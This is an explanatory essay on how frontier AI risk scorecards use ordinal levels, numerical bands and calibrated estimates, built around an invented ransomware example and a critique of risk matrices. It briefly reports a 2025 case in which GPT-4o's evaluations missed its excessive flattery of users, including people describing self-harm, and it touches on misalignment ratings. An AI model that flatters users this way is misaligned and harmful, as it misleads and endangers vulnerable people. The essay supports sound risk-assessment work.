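# Ordinal and Calibrated Scores in Frontier AI Risk Assessment

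## What a frontier AI risk scorecard records

A risk scorecard for a frontier AI system is a summary in which assessors score each risk they have examined, often once without safeguards and once with them. The score may be a level, such as low, moderate or high, or a number, such as a probability or an expected loss in dollars per year.

The systems that count as "frontier" change over time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, apply the term to general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and their 2024 examples (GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra) are no longer among the most advanced. Such systems are hard to score. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant know what the plant is for and can draw on decades of component failures. For frontier AI, most risk estimates are still qualitative, and the numbers that exist tend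 to come from consulting experts, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

Regulators have so far let companies choose the format of their risk estimates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk. A company may answer with a word ("moderate", "critical"), a pair of words ("unlikely, high impact"), a pair of numerical ranges or a full probability distribution. How a reader can use the estimate depends a good deal on which format the company chooses.

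### A sample row

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) outlines a simple case in which criminal groups use AI to attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The row below builds on that case and is printed vertically to fit the page. All its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
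| Scenario | Criminal groups with moderate resources use the model to collect email addresses, write malware and draft phishing messages, then hold small firms' data to ransom |
| Likelihood, before mitigation | 1,500 attempted attacks a year, of which 10% succeed |
| Severity | $200,000 lost per successful attack |
| Score before mitigation | High ($20 million a year in added loss) |
| Safeguard | A filter that blocks requests for malware and phishing text, with bans for accounts that keep trying |
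| Score after mitigation | Moderate ($5 million a year in added loss) |
| Evidence | Tests of the model's hacking skills; records of past attacks; expert judgement about attackers; attempts by hired testers to get round the filter |

If 10% of 1,500 attempts a year succeed, the 150 successful attacks cost $30 million at $200,000 each. The same groups would have caused $10 million of damage without the model, so the score counts only the $20 million that the model adds. The level depends on the added loss per year: low is under $1 million, moderate is $1 million to $10 million, high is $10 million to $100 million, and critical is more than $100 million.

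The row starts with scenario, likelihood and severity because together they describe a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adopts an older definition from safety engineering, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Likelihood and severity have no meaning without a scenario to apply to. The row also covers less than a label like "cyber risk" suggests, since it describes one kind of attacker on one path to one kind of loss. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a single frontier AI risk may be a whole family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. They do not settle how many scores such a family needs.

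### Capability is an input to risk

Developers mostly measure capability, meaning what a model can do in tests, such as finding a software flaw or writing a convincing phishing message. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. Touzet and colleagues write that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, whose output must be in units of likelihood and harm.

The sample row shows why. Suppose the tests are sound and the model does raise attackers' success rate to 10%. With 1,500 attempts a year, the loss is $30 million. With only 150 attempts, because few criminals can get access to the model or few want to use it, the loss is $3 million, though the model's capability is the same. Koessler and colleagues list the missing factors: how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Companies that set limits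 based only on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and not on how likely that harm is, may set them too strictly.

Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its eventual users will have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states more generally that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst case. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive tendency to flatter and agree with users, including those describing self-harm.

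That example concerns what the model was inclined to do, which researchers call its propensity. The same document treats propensity as another factor in judging how likely a capability is to cause harm. In the ransomware row, propensity matters mainly as a tendency to comply or refuse, since a human attacker makes the plans. It would matter far more if the AI system itself took the harmful action.

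Capability tests can still be a good basis for decisions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to evaluate than risk, and use explicit limits on risk to help set those thresholds. But a scorecard is misleading when it lists a capability test result in a column headed "risk".

### What levels and numbers permit

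*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, is the classic account of what one may do with a score. Stevens defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and different rules produce different scales. Three of his scale types matter here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. For example, minerals can be ranked by hardness by seeing which scratches which. This ranking can identify the median mineral, but subtracting one rank from another is not valid because the step from first to second may not be the same size as the step from second to third.

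An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Differences on it can be compared. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, and the two gaps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86). Ratios aren't meaningful because they depend on where zero is set, so 20 is twice 10 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

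A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal steps and a true zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether measured in metres or feet. Values on a ratio scale can be meaningfully ranked, subtracted and divided.

One rule applies to all three types. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states that one should use only statistics that remain valid when the measurements are recorded in a different but equally legitimate way. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that this rule ignores important developments in data analysis, but it is still useful for checking scorecards.

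Suppose an assessor codes low, moderate, high and critical as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and compares two models by their average. The first model has one low risk and one critical risk, so it averages 2.5. The second has two high risks, so it averages 3 and looks worse. If the assessor codes critical as 10 instead, the first model averages 5.5 and looks much worse than the second, though neither model has changed. The new code is just as legitimate because it keeps the levels in the same order. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal, and the steps between risk levels can be very unequal. He did not want to outlaw such averages, though, because he thought they often led to fruitful results.

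Dollars per year and probabilities are ratio scales, so $5 million is a quarter of $20 million. The labels "moderate" and "high" alone aren't enough to calculate such a ratio.

Bands sit between ordinal and calibrated scores. Once an assessor ties "high" to a range of $10 million to $100 million, the word has some numerical meaning, though perhaps less than it seems to. A fall from high to moderate could be from $10.1 million to $9.9 million, or from $99 million to just over $1 million. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Its risk report card deliberately uses bands as wide as an order of magnitude for likelihood and severity, because the historical data needed for precise probabilities is scarce or missing.

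The usual name for this middle ground, "semi-quantitative", has at least two meanings. Koessler and colleagues use it for ranges of numerical values, such as 1% to 5%. Touzet and colleagues use it for numbers that assessors attach to otherwise qualitative judgements. The difference matters because a range is a claim about the world that could turn out false, while a "3" written next to the word "high" may be just another label for "high".

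### Calibration and precision

A source of estimates is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five should happen. If a calibrated expert gives a hundred ranges and is 90% sure that each one contains the true value, about ninety of them should.

Calibration is therefore a property of a track record. If a forecaster gives an attack a 20% chance of success, the outcome of that one attack cannot show whether she is well calibrated. This makes calibration hard to test in frontier AI, where the most serious harms are rare or have never occurred. Assessors who want to apply scoring rules or other calibration tests usually have to find related questions with known answers.

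Precision is how narrow an estimate is. "9.7%" is more precise than "between 5% and 20%", but it may come from a much less reliable source. The 10% success rate in the sample row is precise enough, but expressing it as a number did not calibrate it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different domains or allocate resources.

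A verbal level such as "unlikely" needs a range before it can be checked against outcomes as a number can, because without one it is consistent with almost any record. If "unlikely" means 5% to 20%, then 5% to 20% of the events given that label should happen, and anyone who keeps a record can see whether they do.

### With and without the model, with and without safeguards

The two scores in the sample row depend on two comparisons, one between a world with the AI system and a world without it, and the other between the system with its safeguards and the same system without them.

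| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss a year | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million | none |
| With the model, before mitigation | 1,500 | 10% | $30 million | $20 million |
| With the model, after mitigation | 1,250 | 6% | $15 million | $5 million |

The first line records the baseline risk, which is the risk in the same scenario without the AI system. Added risk, which many sources call marginal risk, is what remains after subtracting the baseline. Risk before mitigation (or inherent risk) is the risk without the safeguards under assessment, and risk after mitigation (or residual risk) is the risk with them. Every line of the table assumes that other protections, such as spam filters, backups and the police, remain in place.

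The safeguard prevents $15 million of loss a year, which is half of the total loss and three quarters of the added loss. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's report of "a 75% reduction" unless it names the baseline.

Assessors have to estimate the baseline, because after release nobody can observe the world without the model, and they also have to choose its date. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches among developers. Some fix the baseline at a point in time; Anthropic, when the Forum's survey appeared, measured risk before mitigation against a 2023 baseline. Others ask what a model adds to the tools already available, as Meta did in looking for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not produce. A fixed baseline is consistent but does not reflect changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those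 changes but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the earlier example, four successive models might each raise the loss $5 million above the level reached with the previous models. Each would score moderate, even though together they would add $20 million, which is high.

The line "before mitigation" also raises a practical problem, since a company would rarely release a dangerous model without safeguards in order to measure its risk. Under the European Commission code, companies should instead compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out the most it can do.

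According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically assess first whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy. The first result is a finding about capability and the second is a judgement about risk, so if a scorecard used the first for its "before" column and the second for its "after" column, the difference between them would not measure the effect of the safeguards.

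Anyone who relies on a row like the sample needs to know which decisions a level such as "high" can support and which need a figure. They also need a way to find out if the level or the figure is wrong. The true values behind the $30 million and the $15 million are unknown, so users also need to know when the fall from one to the other is still informative, for instance when the same error affects both.

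## Deciding what the scores must support

Before choosing a scale, an assessor needs to know which decision the scores will serve. Developers use risk scores to trigger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, decide which risks to address first, judge whether safeguards are adequate, and compare models. They also publish scores to inform people outside the company.

Some of these uses need only the order of the scores. Others need a ratio, which shows how many times larger one risk is than another. The most demanding need an absolute level, which can be understood on its own because the assessor has tied it to an amount of harm or to a condition others can check.

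| Use | What the score must provide | Question in the ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering safeguards at a threshold | An absolute level, accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on | Is the added loss above $10 million a year? |
| Ranking risks for attention | Order only, if each level means the same for every risk; a ratio if money or staff will follow the scores in proportion | Is ransomware a bigger problem than the other risks on the scorecard? |
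| Judging whether a mitigation suffices | An absolute level for the risk that remains | Is $5 million a year acceptable? |
| Comparing systems or versions | Order to show which is riskier, a ratio to show by how much; either way, the same scale and test conditions | Does the next model add more than $20 million a year? |
| Informing the public | An absolute level, in terms that readers understand as the assessor does | What should the owner of a small firm take "high" to mean? |

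Some decisions need an absolute level of risk, and it is easy to use a ratio instead. In the ransomware example, the filter cuts the added loss by three quarters, from $20 million to $5 million a year. A filter that cut it from $20 billion to $5 billion would achieve the same relative reduction, but few people would find the result acceptable. The ratio is still useful to an engineer choosing between two filters, who only needs to know which removes more.

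A threshold may not need a number. For example, testers can check whether a model can carry out a whole ransomware attack without human help, and a company can tie a safeguard to that condition without estimating any losses. The condition a case must meet to receive a level is called an anchor.

### OpenAI's first scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described a scorecard with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The scorecard covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with a written definition of each level in each category. A model reached "medium" in cybersecurity if it made attackers markedly more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. One way to reach "critical" was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in all software projects, without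 human help.

Each category received one score before mitigation and one after. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of a model, one tuned for misuse with no safeguards and one with safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or below. If a score before mitigation was high, OpenAI also had to tighten security against theft of the model. It described its levels above "low" as speculative, and the only completed scorecard it published with the framework was an invented sample.

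These levels worked well for setting thresholds, since each rule referred to a level and each level was defined by a condition. They were less suited to ranking risks. In persuasion, "medium" meant that a model's content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. The definitions don't show that this is as harmful as a twofold time saving for hackers, which was also a medium risk, so they don't establish that two medium risks deserved equal attention.

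The score after mitigation had a different weakness. Its definitions described what a model can do, so it could reflect a safeguard that makes the model refuse or fail, but it had no natural way to reflect one that reduces risk without changing the model's abilities. OpenAI listed one such safeguard, restricting access to trusted users, as a possible mitigation. Banning accounts in the ransomware example is another, since it can reduce the number of attempted attacks without making the model worse at writing malware.

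### High and Critical since 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. That is a good reason if levels exist only to trigger action, but it means that a model just short of High looks the same to an outsider as one nowhere near it.

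OpenAI also stopped giving a score after mitigation. A High model now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, based on the model's capability, the ways it could cause harm, evidence about the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide. OpenAI notes in the change log that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability, so measures such as trusted access or account bans can count under the new procedure. The procedure has no published level of risk that would count as sufficiently small.

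A more ambitious way to make that judgement is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for using such arguments before continuing large training runs. The company called full safety cases an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Unlike a one-word score, a safety case can include the reasoning behind a judgement, but it still needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

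OpenAI applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the model. By 1 September the company had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop attacks on them, all without human direction. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened protections.

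This is a reasonable way to use a level for triggering safeguards. A company doesn't need to know how many attacks a model will cause to decide that it needs stronger protection, and "we cannot rule it out" can be enough to act on. The word is easier to misread when it is used to inform the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, but the designation measured capability, not the risk that remained after OpenAI added its protections. The 2023 rules applied to the score after mitigation, which no longer exists, but a reader who remembered them might even conclude that OpenAI had released a model it had promised not to release.

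The definition had also changed. In 2023, the first route to "critical" in cybersecurity required exploits across all software projects. The 2025 wording requires them in many hardened, real-world critical systems, which is easier to satisfy. A model could therefore move from "high" to "Critical" between versions without becoming more capable. More changes were expected by the time Astra was released. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Anyone comparing models across these years has to check which definitions each score used.

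### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the point at which a capability calls for extra precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the company's risk areas had only one such level. The company associates the levels with a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define "heightened" or "severe". It does link them to specific grades of security against theft and explain why. For instance, it recommends much stronger security if a thief could use a stolen model to build still more powerful ones.

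A single level per area can trigger a precaution, but it can't rank two models that have both passed it. Google DeepMind also treats its levels for misalignment, in which a model acts against human intentions, as exploratory and has not tied them to an explicit statement of what risk it would accept.

In 2026 Anthropic rated its misalignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can infer that Anthropic judged the risk to have risen, but they can't tell from the words alone by how much. The ratings could describe a change from one in a million to one in 100,000 or, as some readers would interpret them, from 1% to 5%.

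The change from "very low" to "low" also doesn't show why the rating changed. The newer model might be more inclined to misbehave, or more able to do damage if it did. It might also behave just like its predecessor, but with weaker evidence for its safety. To distinguish these cases, a reader would need the anchor for each word and the evidence for the change. It would also help to know whether "low" leads to any precaution that "very low" does not. If both lead to the same decision, the change serves to inform the public and other researchers, and a written explanation may do that better than the rating.

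### What the European code permits

The EU's code of practice treats risk estimates and risk tiers differently. An estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so it can be a score, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate".

The requirements for tiers are stricter. A tier is a level that a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code requires tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though companies may add other quantities, including risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin and justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. For risks outside the code's specified list, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

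The code thus leans towards basing the decision on capability and lets the company estimate harm in whatever form it can manage. The company still has to connect the two, which is hard to do convincingly if its estimate is a single undefined word.

Vague wording also has legal consequences in California. Under the state's SB-53, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and can face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to act at a stated level.

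### The case for numerical tiers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a common standard for risk tiers. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), recommends numerical tiers wherever assessors can model the risk. Such a tier might be "an X% chance of Y harm", with Y in deaths or dollars. Its main argument is that assessors can use numbers to connect a dangerous capability to the harm it is expected to cause, and to see whether a safeguard makes that harm less likely or less severe.

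Cybersecurity is their leading candidate. It has established methods and a baseline from before advanced AI. Smaller harms are likely to appear before larger ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones, and existing incident reports should reveal many of these early attacks. Assessors could then use the outcomes to correct their estimates. The ransomware example has all these features. With an engineered pathogen, there would be no such series of smaller events to learn from before the first attack.

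Where the error bars would be unacceptably wide, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios instead of numbers. The top tier would be a harmful scenario fully realized, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. They mention loss of control over an AI system, where the possible outcomes vary enormously, and damage to fundamental rights, which may be qualitative by nature. If scenarios don't work either, they recommend tiers based on capability.

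This order of preference has a practical advantage over requiring a number for every risk, because assessors can easily leave out a risk that has no number. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has explicitly excluded nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks from its framework because it considers studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. A scenario or capability tier would let a company include such a risk without claiming to know its probability.

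Numerical tiers would also allow what the memo calls a risk budget. A company would estimate how much each available safeguard reduces risk and what it costs, then choose any combination that brings the total risk down to an acceptable level. To do this, it would need a scale that gives both ratios and absolute levels. From the labels "high" and "moderate" alone, a company could not tell whether two cheap filters reduce risk as much as one expensive one. Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators might instead prescribe safeguards for each tier while the science is immature, or if they do not trust companies to make the trade-off well.

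SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, puts more weight on a stated risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that without one, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have little to examine. An explicit tolerance also shows when a company later weakens its standards.

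An assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria found no risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of it would be too high. xAI specified more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also without a probability. No company set a properly measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

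Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The scores cover only written commitments as they stood at the time, and Anthropic replaced the version under review in February 2026. They don't measure unpublished practices or whether a company kept its promises.

The reviewers also have a stake in the result. They work or have worked for SaferAI, which builds numerical models of cyber risk. They derived their criteria from a framework that some of them proposed earlier. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The reviewers disclose the source of the criteria and the work for G42, and publish the reasoning behind every score. Still, a company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle will lose marks under these criteria,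 so its low score is not independent evidence that it needs numerical tolerances.

The review's percentages illustrate the problem of scales. The reviewers gave each criterion one of seven marks from 0% to 100%, with 25% for "partially addressed" and 50% for "moderately addressed", and then took weighted averages. The marks are ordered levels with numbers attached, and nothing establishes that the step from 25% to 50% equals the step from 50% to 75%. With different numbers, the gap between Anthropic and Cohere would probably remain, but Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI may not. The top score for risk analysis also differs between the review's text and table, with 30% for Meta in one and 28% for OpenAI in the other.

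### Why developers still use capability thresholds

Developers have practical reasons for attaching decisions to capability. OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if tests can measure a capability that closely corresponds to the potential for severe harm. It releases models often, so it wants automated tests it can repeat for each release, with slower expert studies to check them. The thresholds describe concrete things a model could do or help someone do, so testers know what to look for, although deciding whether a model has crossed one still involves judgement.

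Timing also matters because some protections, such as better security, take time to build. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to forecast when models would reach its higher levels for this reason. A threshold based on observed losses would come too late to plan those protections, but a developer can test capability during training, long before there are any attacks to count.

According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that all leading developers share a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Common standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind less cautious rivals. OpenAI favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations.

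Perplexity is not well suited to comparing companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories. The measure also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A company might be able to use perplexity to track its own models' progress, but perplexity doesn't measure harm, so someone would still have to work out which value is dangerous and why.

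Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose combining the two approaches by using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds. A limit might, for example, cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given loss to cybercrime. They consider risk limits more principled, since people ultimately want to avoid harm, but would let risk estimates inform a company's decisions without determining them. As estimates become more reliable, risk limits could play a more direct part in those decisions.

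This position is closer to SaferAI's than it first appears. SaferAI also wants measurable indicators to trigger safeguards, and would use the tolerance to justify where those indicators are set. The groups also overlap. Schuett co-wrote the Oxford memo with Campos, Murray and Papadatos, who worked on SaferAI's review. The two positions still differ on how far a company should trust a risk estimate when it points to a different decision from the capability test.

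Whether an estimate can settle a decision depends partly on how close it is to the threshold. Suppose the $5 million estimate for the ransomware scenario after mitigation could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true added loss could then be anywhere from about $1.7 million to $15 million a year, a range that includes the $10 million line between moderate and high. The estimate can inform the decision but shouldn't settle it. If the estimate were $500,000 with the same uncertainty, the true figure would be at most $1.5 million, which is still below the line.

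Caputo and colleagues would handle the first case with a safety buffer, a margin that grows with the possible error and the severity of the tier. To guard against a threefold error, the company would have to treat any estimate above about $3.3 million as high. The filter would then fail, even though it removes three quarters of the added loss. The company would need either a better filter or a more reliable estimate.

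## Building an ordinal scale

The safety buffer in the ransomware example works only if the assessor has a figure and some idea of how far off it could be. For many frontier AI risks nobody has either. An ordinal scale needs less, because the assessor only has to decide which of a few written conditions the evidence meets. Building such a scale takes five steps:

1. Fix the scenario and the time period.
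2. Choose the number of levels.
3. Write an observable anchor for each level.
4. Decide how likelihood and severity combine.
5. Set an action for each result.

### Scenario, period and number of levels

A likelihood is ambiguous until an assessor has fixed the scenario and the period. In the ransomware example, 150 attacks succeed each year once criminals have the model, and each costs $200,000. One successful attack is almost certain and fairly cheap. A whole year of such attacks is just as certain, but the model adds $20 million to its cost. A scale of yearly likelihoods works only if the event is the whole year of attacks, since otherwise it counts only one of the 150.

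*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Engineers can rate drivers' exposure to a dangerous situation by how often it occurs or by how much driving time it takes up, and the choice can change the rating. Dropping one grade, from D to C, can halve the work of developing a product, so an assessor may be tempted to choose whichever measure gives the lower grade.

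The number of levels in a scale should depend on how many different responses are available. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A common principle in safety engineering requires operators to reduce risks between such limits as far as is reasonably practicable. The two limits therefore create three levels, each with its own response. A fourth level would need its own response or another reason to record the difference.

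Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so they may use only three of five levels. Designers sometimes add a more extreme level so that people will use the one before it. A scale with an even number of levels has no middle level, which forces assessors to lean one way.

The levels must also cover every case. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer, an information-services company, criticises the severity table of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, because it has no obvious place for an accident with one or two deaths. An assessor would have to put that accident at the same level as the loss of an aircraft with mass casualties.

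### Writing the anchors

A good anchor lets two independent assessors assign the same level to the same evidence. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* sets thresholds according to how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a catastrophic scenario. On its own, that phrase would be too vague for an anchor, because one assessor might count a well-written phishing email as a substantial contribution while another might require a complete attack.

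A testable scale for the ransomware scenario could start from an experiment. Two groups of 20 IT students who have never attacked a network each get 40 hours to lock the files on a copy of a small firm's network. One group has the model, and the other has only a search engine.

| Level | Vague anchor | Testable anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gives attackers little help | At most 2 more students succeed with the model than with the search engine |
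| 2 | The model gives substantial help | 3 to 9 more students succeed |
| 3 | The model gives very substantial help | At least 10 more students succeed |
| 4 | The model transforms the threat | The model locks the files by itself when given only the firm's name |

A model that meets more than one condition gets the highest level it qualifies for. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a critic can see them and argue that level 3 should start at 8 students instead of 10, which is impossible with a label like "very substantial". A difference of three students between groups this small could be luck, so a company should repeat the test when a result falls near a boundary.

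Like any capability test, this one supplies only part of what a risk estimate needs.

Anchors also become outdated. Krisper gives the example of the EU's energy labels for appliances, which originally ran from A to G. Appliances became so efficient that the EU had to add A+, A++ and A+++, and later redefined the whole scale. A scale for AI capabilities could run out of levels much faster. After a redefinition like OpenAI's, someone would have to rescore old models to compare them with new ones.

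### Two sets of bands

The anchors can be numerical bands when an assessor can roughly estimate how likely a scenario is and how much damage it would do. These bands typically take the following form.

| Level | Yearly likelihood | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $100 million |
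| 4 | 10% to 50% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above $1 billion |

Many assessors multiply the two levels to get a score from 1 to 25. A year of ransomware attacks is almost certain and adds $20 million in losses, so it scores 5 × 3 = 15. An assessor who treated the event as a single attack would score it 5 × 1 = 5.

Multiplication can also put two risks in the wrong order.

| | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss a year |
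|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9% | $900 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $81 million |
| Risk B | 12% | $110 million | 4 × 4 = 16 | $13.2 million |

Risk A's expected loss (likelihood times loss) is six times risk B's, yet risk B gets the higher score. A's likelihood is 9% and B's is 12%, so the boundary at 10% puts B in a higher likelihood band. A's loss is eight times B's, but both fall in the same loss band.

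The order is wrong because the assessor replaced the figures with levels, which removed the information needed to put A above B. B has the higher likelihood level and the same loss level, so no sensible way of combining the levels can rank A higher. Products of ordinal levels have no defined meaning, but adding the levels instead gives the same wrong order, with 7 for A and 8 for B.

The same thing can happen with published scales. Krisper retells an example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks get the top frequency rating, but the severity of an ounce is rated negligible and that of ten pounds marginal or critical, so the weekly leak gets the higher priority. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

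### Cox's results

The fuel example comes from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a priority in each cell, usually green, yellow or red. Cox asked how well these priorities agree with the underlying quantities.

One of his findings is range compression, where very different risks can get the same rating. In the bands above, a $2 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss are both level 5. This is a serious defect for assessing frontier AI risk, where people worry most about outcomes in the open-ended top band.

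Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. To see why the share is so low, suppose hazards are spread evenly over a three-by-three grid with one red cell, three yellow and five green. If a pair is sure to be ranked correctly only when one hazard is red and the other green, that covers 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 of all pairs, or about 12%. But companies don't choose their risks at random, and one that only wants to separate its worst risks from its mildest may do much better.

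Cox showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits likelihood at 50% and loss at $50 million, and rates a risk medium if exactly one of them is high. Suppose also that for every risk, the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. A 15% chance of losing $60 million is then medium, with an expected loss of $9 million, while a 35% chance of losing $40 million is low, with an expected loss of $14 million. Every medium risk here has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so ranking them by coin toss would be better than using the matrix.

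According to the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, which explains the paper's proofs, negative correlation is quite common because many situations mix frequent minor problems with rare serious ones. A scorecard listing both everyday fraud and engineered pandemics would have the same pattern.

Cox's minimum condition for a matrix to avoid the worst errors, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green cell. A line joining risks of equal size slopes downwards across the grid, so if it crosses a shared edge, part of the green cell lies above the line and part of the red cell lies below it. The lowest row and column also cannot contain a red cell, because every cell there contains some risks close to zero.

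Cox added two further conditions. The first, betweenness, is that a small increase in likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red. The second, consistent colouring, is that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this because lines of equal risk are curves and the cells are rectangles, so he required it only for red and green.

If a grid meets all three conditions, its lowest row and column must be green and the next row and column cannot contain red. Three-by-three and four-by-four grids with three colours and equal steps then have only one valid colouring each. In the three-by-three grid, only the top right cell is red.

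Few people would want to use that colouring for catastrophic risks, even though it is logical. With equal steps, the lowest likelihood row runs from zero to 33%, so a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green. The equal steps are at fault, because they put likelihoods of 30% and 0.01% in the same row.

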